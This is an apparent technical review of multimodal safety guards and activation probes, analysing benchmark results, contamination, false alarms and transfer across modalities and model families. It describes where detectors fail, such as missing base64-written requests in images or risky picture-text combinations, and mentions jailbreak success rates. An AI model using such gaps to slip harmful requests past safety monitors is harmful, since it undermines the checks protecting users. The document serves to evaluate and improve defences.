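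Of the 24 request tests for GuardReasoner-Omni, 12 come from datasets that also appear in its training list. The paper gives every score and the size of every test, so the two halves can be averaged separately, with each test weighted by its size as in the paper. Scores from Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general model not trained as a guard, indicate how hard the tests are.

| Average F1 on requests | 12 tests from training datasets | 12 other tests |
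|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 84.0 | 89.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.2 | 75.6 |
| Difference | 29.8 | 14.3 |

On datasets the guard hadn't trained on, it leads the general model by 14 points, half its lead on the datasets used in its training. Both models score higher on the unfamiliar datasets, but the general model's score rises much more, so those datasets are easier. The 14-point lead is still useful, and part of it comes from HoliSafe, a set of 4,031 picture-and-text pairs on which the guard scored 92.6 and the general model 55.2.

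The guard's image average of 92.4 depends heavily on one dataset, SPA-VL, which supplies 7,000 of the 14,638 image items and is also in the training list. The guard scored 99.6 on SPA-VL, and without it the image average falls to 85.8. The average is 78.2 on the three datasets of pictures without text, all of which are in the training list.

Some tests are easy for a different reason. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on them. Precision is then always 100%, and for a detection rate r the F1 score becomes

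F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

On a test that contains only harmful requests, a guard that misses one in ten gets an F1 of 94.7, and one that flags everything gets 100.

### Synthetic voices and real ones

OmniGuard's audio score of 65.8 averages two very different results. The 7B guard scored 87.8 on WildGuardMix-TTS, where a speech synthesiser reads written prompts aloud, and 43.7 on MuTox, which consists of real speech that people labelled for toxicity.

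OmniGuard scored low on MuTox even though its training data included 13,617 MuTox clips. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B also had MuTox in its training data and scored only 45.4 on its own version of the test. GPT-4o scored 38.7 on OmniGuard's version.

The gap could have several causes, which the published results don't separate. The synthesised test speech is clear and has no background noise, and the same synthesiser produced 10,000 of OmniGuard's training examples. Real speakers mumble, interrupt each other and can insult somebody through tone alone. The tests also measure different things, since WildGuardMix-TTS covers harmful requests and MuTox covers toxic remarks, and F1 tends to be lower where unsafe items are rarer. MuTox sounds more like the speech that a voice assistant like the one handling the invoice would receive, but the content of WildGuardMix-TTS is closer to what people would say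 to it.

GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average of 86.0 looks better mainly because of the tests it includes. The general Qwen3-Omni already scored about 95 or more on three of the five audio tests, and those three contain 59% of the items. On the other two, MuTox and an audio version of NVIDIA's Nemotron safety dataset, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B averages 67.3. It scored 80.3 on the Nemotron test, slightly below Qwen3-Omni's 82.4.

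The Nemotron audio test has exactly as many requests (1,928) and replies (813) as the text dataset Aegis 2.0, so it is almost certainly the same material read aloud. If so, the two allow a rare direct comparison of typed and spoken requests. The guard model GuardReasoner-Omni 7B scored 86.5 on the typed requests, ahead of Qwen3-Omni's 80.3, but 80.3 on the spoken ones, behind Qwen3-Omni's 82.4.

### What an outside test found

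In *Omni-UBench*, Junhao Wang and colleagues tested both released guards on harmful inputs and on ordinary harmless ones, such as general-knowledge questions and everyday video clips. They also tested general models, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which had only an instruction to act as a moderator. All figures here are percentages.

| | OmniGuard 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
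| **False alarms** | | | |
| Text | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pictures with text | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| Speech with text | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| Video with text | 5 | 47 | 2 |
| **Detection** | | | |
| Joint risk, picture and text | 8 | 73 | 58 |
| Harmful picture, harmless text | 71 | 100 | 80 |
| Harmful video alone | 26 | 8 | 65 |

GuardReasoner-Omni flagged nearly half of the harmless videos, a false-alarm rate too high for any product. OmniGuard rarely raised false alarms, but it caught only 8% of the joint-risk cases, the problem that Boyu Zhu and colleagues illustrated with their rooftop example.

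OmniGuard's training data probably explains this. It contained only about 2,240 picture-and-text pairs, roughly 1% of the total, all from VLSBench, a dataset in which the picture is unsafe by itself. The training data therefore included few if any pairs whose picture and text were harmless separately but dangerous together. GuardReasoner-Omni may have the reverse problem. Two of the datasets used to train it on text combined with pictures or video, VLSBench and Video-SafetyBench, contain only harmful cases, so it could have learned to treat the combination itself as a sign of harm.

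GuardReasoner-Omni scored 100% on harmful pictures with harmless text, but the test came from VLSBench, which it had trained on. It also detected nearly everything in Video-SafetyBench, another training dataset, but only 8% of the harmful videos in a collection it had not seen in training. Those videos are also of a different kind, showing the harmful idea as a generated image or as writing, so the lack of training on them may not fully explain the drop. Even so, a drop from near 100% to 8% is a good reason to distrust a model's video score on a dataset it trained on.

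MiMo-V2.5 (91.9) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.6) beat every purpose-built guard on the benchmark's overall score, which combines detection with false alarms. The best purpose-built guard, OmniGuard 7B, scored 86.0. MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as OmniGuard 7B, so few companies would want to run it on every message. Wang and colleagues gave all the models the same instructions, which differ from those the two guards were trained with, and this may have lowered the guards' scores.

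### The wording of the question

Instructions can make a large difference to Llama Guard's scores. Other teams often use this series of guard models from Meta as a baseline. On OmniGuard's five text tests, the first three versions averaged F1 scores of 32.7, 61.1 and 66.0. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also reads pictures, scored 0.0 on all three image tests because it flagged no pictures. Its accuracy was still 64.2%, since most of the pictures were safe. Meta designed it to judge conversations about images, but these tests contained images with no conversation.

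Its successor, Llama Guard 4, has a milder version of the same problem. Zhenhao Zhu and colleagues found that it averaged 62.8 on text and 38.8 on images, with 48.6 on SPA-VL's image-text pairs but only 3.9 on the LlavaGuard dataset's images.

The same mismatch seems to have lowered the score of the general model Qwen3-Omni-30B. It scored 0.0 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, when the instructions asked whether "the human user's request" was harmful, but a video of a robbery isn't a request. When Wang and colleagues asked the same model to judge "user content", it reached an F1 of 85 on a different set of videos. The difference in datasets is unlikely to explain the whole 85-point gap. The weak baseline also exaggerates GuardReasoner-Omni's advantage, including in the comparison of familiar and unfamiliar tests above.

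Different teams can get different results for the same model on the same test. On ToxicChat's 5,083 test messages, Boyu Zhu and colleagues measured an F1 of 37.7 for Llama Guard 3, and Zhenhao Zhu and colleagues measured 48.7. A lead of two or three points over a score from another team's paper is therefore very weak evidence that a model is better.

### Guards that take the policy as an input

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni were trained on one definition of unsafe content, and changing it means retraining them. A second group of guards receives the policy along with the content, so an operator could allow instructions for breaking into a computer on a security research site and forbid them on a homework helper.

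The French company Mistral built one of these, which *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes. It has 3 billion parameters and treats moderation as a yes-or-no question. The operator supplies a note on how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the content itself. When it judges content, the guard computes scores for only two possible answers, "yes" and "no", and combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

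s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the two are equal, s is 0.5, and if "yes" leads by 1.5, s is 0.82. By default, an s above 0.5 counts as a violation, and the operator can change this threshold.

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on 54.1 million examples, many of which repeat the same content with a different question. For example, a text about a beating should get "yes" for physical violence and "no" for kidnapping. This teaches the guard to answer the specific question instead of flagging anything unpleasant. To test this, they wrote new categories and had language models generate test cases for them. Shieldstral scored 91.3, against 94.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times larger and writes out its reasoning before answering. The test cases were all synthetic text, so they don't measure how well Shieldstral follows a new policy about images.

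On three image tests, Shieldstral averaged 83.8 and OmniGuard 77.6. But Calvi and colleagues labelled a picture with text as unsafe if either part was unsafe. Under that rule the rooftop pair is safe because neither part is unsafe alone, so Shieldstral's training wouldn't have taught it to recognise risk that comes only from the combination.

SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, takes a list of rules as input. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes how the developers relabelled the same content under edited rules, so adding an exemption could change an example's label from unsafe to safe. In its slow mode, the guard gives a quick verdict, checks the rules one at a time and then gives a reviewed answer. Because the quick verdict could bias the reasoning after it, the developers left the first word out of the reinforcement learning update. The reward for the final answer is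 0.8 for the right verdict and 0.2 for naming the right rule. A hybrid mode stops after the quick verdict if the guard is confident enough.

The SingGuard Team reports that when policies change at run time, SingGuard in slow mode reaches an accuracy of 0.7415, compared with 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model. The difference therefore reflects the gain from training a guard, not the effect of giving it a policy. The team's benchmark has 2,000 cases with changed policies, enough to make the 9.5-point gap convincing. However, the team produced the test rules in much the same way as its training rules, and SingGuard still got about a quarter of the cases wrong, so an operator who writes an unusual rule should test it before relying on it.

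Operators can also remove protections by accident when they write a custom policy. According to inclusionAI's *SingGuard* documentation, the guard then judges content only against the operator's rules, which replace the default categories. A company that supplied only a rule about confidential invoices would lose the default rules on violence and sexual content unless it copied them in.

Neither Shieldstral nor SingGuard reads audio or video. In the *Multi2AV-Safety* experiments, both received only the text of requests that combined text with a video clip. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) lists "broader multimodal safety" among the company's next steps but does not mention video or audio.

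The newer *SafeAtlas-VL* guards also handle only text and images, but they address two of the weaknesses described above. Their 1.5 million training examples have five levels of risk instead of two, so a borderline case can get a middling score. The training data also excludes the training sets of the benchmarks used for testing, and the 8B guard still beat the previous best by about 4% in F1. The most recent guard for video and sound is PerceptGuard, which *Multi2AV-Safety* introduces to check requests to video generators.

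## Does a detector work on a kind of input it was not trained on?

Labelled examples of unsafe text are easy to find, but unsafe speech, pictures and video are harder to collect. A company with a good text detector would therefore like to use it on the invoice assistant's speech without first collecting thousands of unsafe recordings. A filter that reads words would need a transcript, but an activation probe, which reads the model's internal states, might not. Somewhere in its middle layers, a multimodal model turns sound into vectors that text can influence, as Harwath and colleagues found in Gemma 4. If spoken and typed versions of a request produce nearly the same internal states there, the probe should treat them nearly alike.

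### How close is close enough?

At one layer of the model, a large set of typed requests produces internal states with distribution P, and the same requests read aloud produce states with distribution Q. A detector that flags every state in a set A has a flag rate of P(A) on the typed requests and Q(A) on the spoken ones.

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two distributions on any set of states. The detector's set A is one of those sets, so

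|Q(A) − P(A)| ≤ TV

TV depends on the worst possible set, which makes it hard to estimate. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier:

KL = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z) / P(z))

The sum runs over all possible states z. KL is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that TV is at most √(KL/2), and therefore

|flag rate on speech − flag rate on typing| ≤ √(KL/2)

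*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound for the share of a model's replies that are unsafe, and the same steps work for the share of inputs that a detector flags.

Suppose there are two possible states. Typed requests land in each state 50% of the time, while spoken requests land in the first state 60% of the time. A detector that flags the first state therefore flags 50% of typed requests and 60% of spoken ones. KL is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02, so the bound is about √(0.02/2), or 10 points, which almost exactly matches the actual difference. The bound rises to 50 points at KL = 0.5 and to 100 points or more from KL = 2 upward, where it no longer limits the difference.

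The bound applies separately to harmful and harmless requests, and is much more useful for the harmful ones. With a KL divergence of 0.02, a detector that catches 90% of harmful typed requests must catch at least 80% of harmful spoken ones. But a false alarm rate of 0.4% on harmless typed requests could rise to 10.4% on spoken ones, which is too high for most products. Limiting that increase to one percentage point would require a KL divergence of 0.0002.

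Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence at the final layer of two open models, using three sets of adversarial prompts in typed and synthesised form. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimates were 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33, which give bounds of 10 points for the first set and 33 for the second, but no guarantee for the third. For InteractiveOmni, all three estimates were above 3, so there is no guarantee for any of the sets.

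Even those two are optimistic, because the team compressed each internal state to 15 numbers before estimating the divergence, and losing information can make two distributions look closer but never further apart. The guarantee strictly covers only detectors that read those 15 numbers. Closeness also lets weaknesses transfer, so a typed jailbreak that works on the model is likely to work when spoken.

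A detector may still work when the divergence is large. The states might differ mainly in a feature that marks the input as audio, and a detector that ignores that feature could work well on both kinds of input.

### When every picture looks a little harmful

The detector can make errors when it does respond to that feature. For example, a text detector might score each state and flag anything above 5, with harmful texts scoring about 8 and harmless ones about 2. If every picture adds 6 to the score, whatever it shows, harmful pictures score about 14 and harmless ones about 8, so the detector flags them all. Harmful pictures still score higher than harmless ones, so subtracting 6 from each picture's score would fix the problem.

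D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini found an offset like this in real models (*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, 2026). They calculated a "refusal direction" by taking a model's average internal state for harmful texts it refused and subtracting its average for harmless texts it answered. They then amplified the part of the model's state that lay along that direction while it captioned pictures.

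In most layers, harmful pictures led to more refusals than harmless ones, so a direction learned from text carries over to images. But at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the harmless pictures, because pictures in general shifted its internal state towards refusal. To measure this shift, the team fed in randomly coloured images with no content and averaged the model's states. They then subtracted that average. The table gives the percentage of pictures refused under the full method, with and without this correction.

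| Model | Harmless, uncorrected | Harmless, corrected | Harmful, uncorrected | Harmful, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 1.3 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 99.2 | 7.3 | 97.1 | 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 63.9 | 10.3 | 72.8 | 70.4 |

The correction takes little compute, needs no unsafe pictures and makes a large difference, but two of the models still refuse 7% and 10% of harmless pictures. The full method also lowered the score of a fourth model, Qwen3.5, from 50.8% to 38.2% on a test of ordinary exam questions with images, partly because the model refused more of the questions.

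The direction also worked on video, though unevenly. On a set of harmful video-and-text requests, refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL 3.5. That set has no harmless videos, so it can't reveal an offset.

These experiments changed the model's behaviour, which is easier than detection in one respect, because steering can add a signal to the model's internal state while a detector can only read a signal that is already there. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that harmful text reliably triggers a model's refusal mechanism but that risky combinations of picture and text often don't. Adding a direction taken from harmful text made the models more likely to refuse those combinations, with less effect on harmless questions. *SafeNexus* (2026) identifies neurons involved in safety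 that text, images and audio share. Training these neurons without any video examples reduced successful attacks involving video, but before training the neurons had responded only weakly. A probe on the original model might therefore find little signal in the cases where the model fails to refuse, such as the rooftop photograph with "I want to fly".

### Picking the layer where modalities line up

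A designer who wants one probe for several modalities has to decide which layer it should read. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *MULTIGUARD*, proposed a way to choose. (Their paper also calls the method OmniGuard, but it has nothing to do with Boyu Zhu's guard model.) They run matched pairs through the model, such as pictures with their captions or recordings with their transcripts, and compute a Universality Score, or U-Score, at each layer:

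U = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the model's state for the i-th text, averaged over its tokens, and bᵢ is the model's state for the matching picture or recording. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first term averages over the N matching pairs and the second over all mismatched pairs.

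If matching pairs have an average similarity of 0.8 and mismatched pairs 0.5, the U-Score is 0.3. A layer that averages 0.95 for both kinds of pair scores zero. The subtraction therefore favours layers whose states depend on meaning. It also hides part of any offset between modalities, because an offset changes both averages. A layer with a high U-Score could therefore still make every picture look harmful to a text detector.

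The U-Score peaked at layer 22 of 28 for pictures in the model Molmo-7B and at layer 21 of 32 for speech in LLaMA-Omni 8B. Verma and colleagues then trained a small network on the states from the chosen layer to label inputs as harmful or harmless. The protected model computes those states anyway, so the check adds very little delay.

However, they trained a new network for each modality, the image network on images and the speech network on speech. The method was the same, but their results don't test whether a detector trained on text works on images. They did test transfer between languages. A text version trained on 37 languages and codes averaged 81.9% accuracy on the 36 it had not trained on, slightly below its 84.9% across all 73. On the 20 codes and ciphers alone, the text version's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 88.3% on widely used languages.

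On six sets of pictures with text, the picture detector caught 95.4% of the harmful cases. It also caught at least 98.8% of harmful requests in four of the five sets of images that contain disguised writing. On the fifth set, where the writing was in base64 (a standard encoding of data as letters and digits), it caught 0.4%. Verma and colleagues point out that their detector depends on what the underlying model can decode. If the model hasn't decoded the writing in a picture, the detector can't identify the request as harmful. But the model is also less likely to carry out a request it can't decode, so these missed requests are less likely to cause harm.

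A bigger problem with the picture results is that they can't measure false alarms, because the test sets contained harmful requests but no harmless pictures. The training data had 3,024 harmful examples and 517 harmless ones, which would have biased the detector toward flagging too much.

Speech was only slightly better. The speech detector averaged 93.1% over nine sets, but only one of them, a collection of online comments, appears to include harmless items. The detector scored lowest on that set, at 82.0%, while the team's text detector scored 93.2% on the same comments in typed form. The team tested five other sets in both forms, and the speech detector scored higher than the text detector on four of them. A detector that flags more of everything, including harmless items, would produce this pattern.

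*Omni-UBench* supplies the missing harmless inputs. The table gives the method's false alarm rates in per cent. The second row covers harmless pictures, recordings and videos paired with questions worded like those in jailbreak tests. For the third row, the testers replaced the content with a blank image, silence, a blank video or a repeated placeholder word.

| Harmless input | Text | Picture | Speech | Video |
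|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspicious wording | not tested | 84 | 59 | 68 |
| Blanked content | 90 | 79 | 84 | 55 |

The method almost never flagged ordinary questions about pictures, but rewording the questions made it flag 84% of them. It seems to have learned what test questions look like. The original training data would encourage this, because the harmful pictures came from two safety collections and the harmless ones from a single set of everyday visual questions, so the wording alone could largely separate them. The results with blanked inputs also suggest this. A different underlying model or different training data might give better results, but the 95.4% figure is not evidence that the detector recognizes harmful content in pictures.

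### Reading the refusal before it happens

A second method avoids training a classifier at all. At its last layer, a language model compares its internal state with every word in its vocabulary to choose what comes next. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, make the same comparison at earlier layers and measure how strongly the state points towards words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". For layer l, the score is

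F_l = cos(h_l, r)

where h_l holds the layer's score for each word in the vocabulary, and r has a 1 for each of about twenty refusal words and a 0 for every other word. The method combines F_l over the layers where a few unsafe examples stood out most from safe ones, and flags an input if the total passes a threshold.

All four of the team's test sets include safe inputs. The results are given as AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

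| Model | XSTest (typed) | FigTxt (typed) | FigImg (pictures) | MM-SafetyBench (pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

The middle two columns are the useful comparison because their harmful requests come from the same collection, typed as instructions in one and written inside an image in the other. Moving the request into an image lowers the score by 0.10 to 0.14 on every model, though the harmless inputs also differ, so the drop isn't purely an effect of modality. The near-perfect scores in the last column probably reflect an easy test, because its harmless inputs are ordinary questions about pictures, whereas XSTest's harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones.

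Neither text nor pictures were new to the method, because the refusal words came from harmful prompts that combined the two, and the examples for choosing layers included both typed and pictured requests. Some of those examples share their wording with the picture tests. AUROC also depends only on the ranking within each test set, so it would not change if every picture's score rose by the same amount. These scores therefore don't help an operator choose between one threshold for both typed and pictured requests and a separate threshold for each.

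Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal appears later in the network when a request includes a picture. In LLaVA, using only the best layers rather than all layers raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.925 on text-only requests and from 0.640 to 0.830 on requests with pictures. A designer who chose a layer using text alone could easily place the probe too early for images.

### Leaving one modality out

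In the most direct experiment, Boyu Zhu and colleagues retrained their guard model, OmniGuard, without safety data for one modality and then tested it on that modality. They repeated this for text, images, video and audio. The first column of the table gives the F1 score of the original Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, taken from their main results. The last two columns give the F1 scores of the OmniGuard versions trained without and with that modality.

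| Test modality | No safety training | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 84.7 | 88.1 |
| Images | 56.3 | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| Video | 66.5 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Leaving a modality out of safety training lowers the detector's score on that modality by at most 3.4 points. Training on the other three still raises the score by at least ten points, and by more than 20 for images, without any labelled images. Safety training seems to teach the model much that isn't specific to one modality, such as what the guidelines count as unsafe and how to give a verdict.

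The paper reports average F1 scores of 81.8 when the detector was trained on the modality being tested and 79.4 when it was not, but these averages cover only text, images and video. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8, which narrows the gap from 2.4 points to 1.7.

The text row doesn't match the rest of the paper either. In the main results, OmniGuard 7B has an F1 of 77.2 and an accuracy of 88.0 on text. In this experiment, versions with less training data have an F1 of 88.1 and an accuracy of 80.1. The F1 and accuracy values in that row may be swapped. Switching them would bring accuracy within 0.1 points of the main result, but F1 would still be about three points higher. If so, the text scores become 77.4 without text training and 80.1 with it, and the four-way averages become 74.0 and 75.5.

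The audio row has an F1 close to the main result of 65.8, but its accuracy of 92.2 looks impossible. OmniGuard 7B correctly classified 75.4% of MuTox, the real-speech half of the audio test. Even a perfect score on the other half would bring the average only to 87.7, and the average in the main results is 82.3. These discrepancies make the exact numbers unreliable, but under any of the likely corrections, leaving a modality out of training still lowers performance only slightly.

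"Unseen" also overstates how new these inputs were, since Qwen2.5-Omni could already interpret pictures and sound. The version trained without images still learned from about 60,000 labelled videos, which are sequences of images. A stricter test would leave out both images and videos.

### Why read-aloud text is a weak test

The audio result is weaker than it looks. Half of the score comes from WildGuardMix-TTS, a read-aloud set whose 1,756 prompts also appear in typed form in one of the text tests. The version trained without audio still had access to nearly 87,000 typed examples from WildGuardMix. It had to recognise the words, which the base model could already do, and then apply what it had learned from similar typed prompts. The same problem affects much of the research on spoken input.

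The version trained without text did worse on WildGuardMix-TTS, although its training data included spoken versions of 10,000 prompts from the collection. Boyu Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge transfers between text and speech with the same meaning, and they are probably right. But the result also means that the test mostly measures familiarity with a collection of written prompts.

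In the notation used earlier for transcripts, I(Y;X|T) is zero for read-aloud text because the words alone determine the label. A pipeline that transcribed speech perfectly and then ran a text detector would give identical results on typed and spoken requests. The KL divergence would be zero and the bound would imply perfect transfer, but the pipeline would still accept the bet placed in a child's voice because the transcript leaves out the voice.

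Verma and colleagues ran most of their speech tests on audio from the same synthesiser that produced their training data, so even the voices were familiar. A convincing test would need real recordings that are harmful because of tone, the speaker's age or background sound, along with harmless recordings of the same words. MuTox does contain real speech, but the leave-one-out results average it with the read-aloud set, which hides how well the detector transferred to MuTox.

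### Training without video

*Omni-UBench* has the best evidence on a modality absent from safety training, and it also tests harmless inputs. It trained two general models, Qwen3-Omni-30B and MiniCPM-o-4.5, as guards on text, pictures and audio, but not video. The table gives the percentage of inputs each model flagged before and after this training.

| Input | Qwen3-Omni before | after | MiniCPM-o before | after |
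|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful video alone | 13 | 46 | 15 | 51 |
| Harmful video with text | 68 | 92 | 43 | 93 |
| Harmless video, ordinary question | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless video, suspicious wording | 16 | 37 | 12 | 74 |

Detection of harmful video more than tripled without any video training. Both results are well above the 26% and 8% that OmniGuard 7B and GuardReasoner-Omni 7B reached on the same clips. Those two guards were trained on video, but they started from a different model.

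The false alarms make the improvement less impressive. After training, MiniCPM-o flagged 93% of harmful videos that came with text, but also 74% of harmless videos that came with similar wording. The gap between those rates fell from 31 points before training to 19 after. The two sets of clips come from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the guard was reacting mainly to the text and had become worse at using the video. Qwen3-Omni did better, with a gap of 52 points before training and 55 after. On SafeWatch, a video set with both harmful and harmless clips, F1 changed little for either model (from 0.85 to 0.84 for Qwen3-Omni and from 0.82 to 0.85 for MiniCPM-o).

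Training on other modalities therefore made both guards more likely to flag video, but not clearly better at distinguishing harmful clips from harmless ones. A company extending a text detector to screenshots or speech could check for the same problem with fairly little work by keeping the wording of its harmful test cases and replacing the pictures or recordings with harmless ones. If the flag rate hardly drops, the detector is still relying only on the text.

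## Does a detector built for one model family work for another?

If the company behind the invoice assistant replaces its model with one from another developer, it can attach a guard model such as OmniGuard to the new model the same day, because the guard runs outside the protected model and reads the same messages, pictures and recordings as before. An activation probe, however, depends on the old model's internal numbers, which the new model doesn't produce.

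### Whose replies did the guard learn from?

An outside guard has to judge replies as well as requests, and models differ in how they write. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guards on replies to jailbreak attempts, grouped by the model that wrote them. Both F1 and calibration error (the average gap between a guard's stated confidence and how often it is right) varied significantly between these groups. The paper suggests that training data is the reason. Aegis-Guard was trained on replies from Mistral and Llama Guard on replies from Meta's own Llama models, while WildGuard and two other guards were trained on replies from a wider range of models and generalised better. The guards differ in other ways too, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

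A detector built for one model family may work less well on another if it reacts to style as well as meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded replies while keeping their meaning, and the safety scores from Llama Guard 3 shifted. Smaller guards were even less consistent. Switching models also changes how the replies are worded, so it could shift a guard's scores too.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, directly measured how well a much simpler detector transfers from one model's replies to another's. The detector counts the words in a reply and learns which ones go with a successful jailbreak. They trained it on replies from one small model and tested it on replies from another. The scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

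| Trained on replies from | Tested on replies from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

Luo and Gowda conclude that detectors transfer better within related families. The Qwen pair does have the best score, but the evidence is weak. Gemma produced only four successful jailbreaks, about 2% of the prompts, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.15, so the true value behind the 0.52 could easily be 0.75. The detector trained on distilgpt2, which is not closely related to Gemma, also beat the 0.67 that Luo and Gowda report for training and testing on Gemma. They used simple rules instead of human reviewers to decide which replies counted as harmful.

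None of the detector's 50 strongest signs of a jailbreak was a word for something harmful, and about a third were phrases typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". A detector like this would probably work on models that share a writing style and fail on models that don't. Modern guard models may have the same weakness, but this result doesn't measure it, because they use far more than word counts.

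### When the guard and the model perceive different things

A guard can also fail on images and audio because it doesn't pick up the same content as the protected model. Gemma 4 12B turns a recording into four times as many vectors as Qwen3.5-Omni does, and the two models learned to recognise speech from different recordings. A guard built on one of them could misrecognise a word that the other gets right. Similarly, a guard could miss small print in a screenshot if it processes images at a lower resolution than the protected model.

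If the guard can read writing in a picture that the model can't, it may raise a false alarm by blocking a request the model would never have understood. If only the model can read the writing, the guard passes an instruction that the model may then follow.

A probe on the protected model avoids most of this problem because it reads the states that the model itself produces from its input. The model often can't understand the requests the probe misses, such as the base64 requests in Verma and colleagues' tests. An outside guard lacks this protection. Companies tend to choose guards that are much smaller than the model they protect, so the model will often understand requests that the guard can't.

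The guard benchmarks described so far test each guard without the model it protects, so they can't measure how often the two disagree about what a file contains. A company could roughly estimate this by comparing the two models' transcripts of the same screenshots and recordings.

### Why two probes can look unrelated

Luo and Gowda point out that a probe needs access to a model's internal states, which closed services usually restrict. The developer of a closed model can run probes on it, but a customer who only sends requests and receives replies can't.

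An open model's internal states are easy to access, but a probe trained on a different model still won't fit them. A simple probe multiplies each number in the model's state h by a learned weight and adds up the results, giving a score w · h. At each layer, the state has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, so a probe trained on one has the wrong number of weights for the other. Even when two models' states have the same length, the 17th number in one has no particular connection to the 17th number in the other.

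*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) trained probes on Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 to detect when a model had begun a harmful reply. Each probe worked well on its own model, but the absolute cosine similarity between any two probes' weights was below 0.02. Mitra took this to mean that the direction for detecting harm was different in each model.

The figure is now in doubt because Mitra added a note to the paper in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. Even a correct figure would be almost no evidence of whether the models share a concept.

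For example, suppose a model's states have only two numbers. For the state (3, 1), a probe with weights (1, 0) gives a score of 3. A second model rotates every state by 90 degrees when storing it and rotates it back whenever it uses it, so the two models behave identically. The second model stores the same state as (−1, 3), and the matching probe has weights (0, 1), which again gives a score of 3. The two probes detect the same thing, but the cosine similarity of their weights is zero. Using the first probe's weights on the second model would give a score of −1.

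Separately trained models have no reason to settle on the same coordinates, so their probes should look like random directions. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average size of the cosine is about

√(2 / (πd))

which is 0.0125 for d = 4,096. About 80% of random pairs would fall below 0.02. Mitra's figure is therefore what anyone should expect if the four models represent harm in the same way, and also if they represent it in completely different ways.

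### Close relatives share coordinates

Models trained from the same starting point are a different case, because further training usually begins with the old coordinates and shifts them. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four Qwen and Llama base models, which had not yet been taught to act as assistants. Tsatsos then ran the probes unchanged on two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on long answers from DeepSeek-R1.

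The probes were tested on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions that sound alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?") with harmful ones in similar words. In the successor models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Part of the rotation seems to have been into directions along which the prompts barely vary, so it had little effect on the scores.

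The probes had weaknesses on their original models that remained after transfer to other models. They wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of a separate set of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Tsatsos also cites earlier work on models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, where a direction used to detect that behaviour worked across models built on the same base model but not across those built on different ones.

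*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) swapped probes between two even more closely related models, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA 1.5. These are diffusion language models, which start with a blank reply and fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. One probe reads the states for the prompt, another reads those at the blank positions, and a weighted average of their scores determines whether the request is refused. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, over nine kinds of attack.

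| Protected model | No detector | Its own probes | Probes from the other variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.29 | 3.31 | 4.31 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 61.05 | 4.00 | 2.62 |

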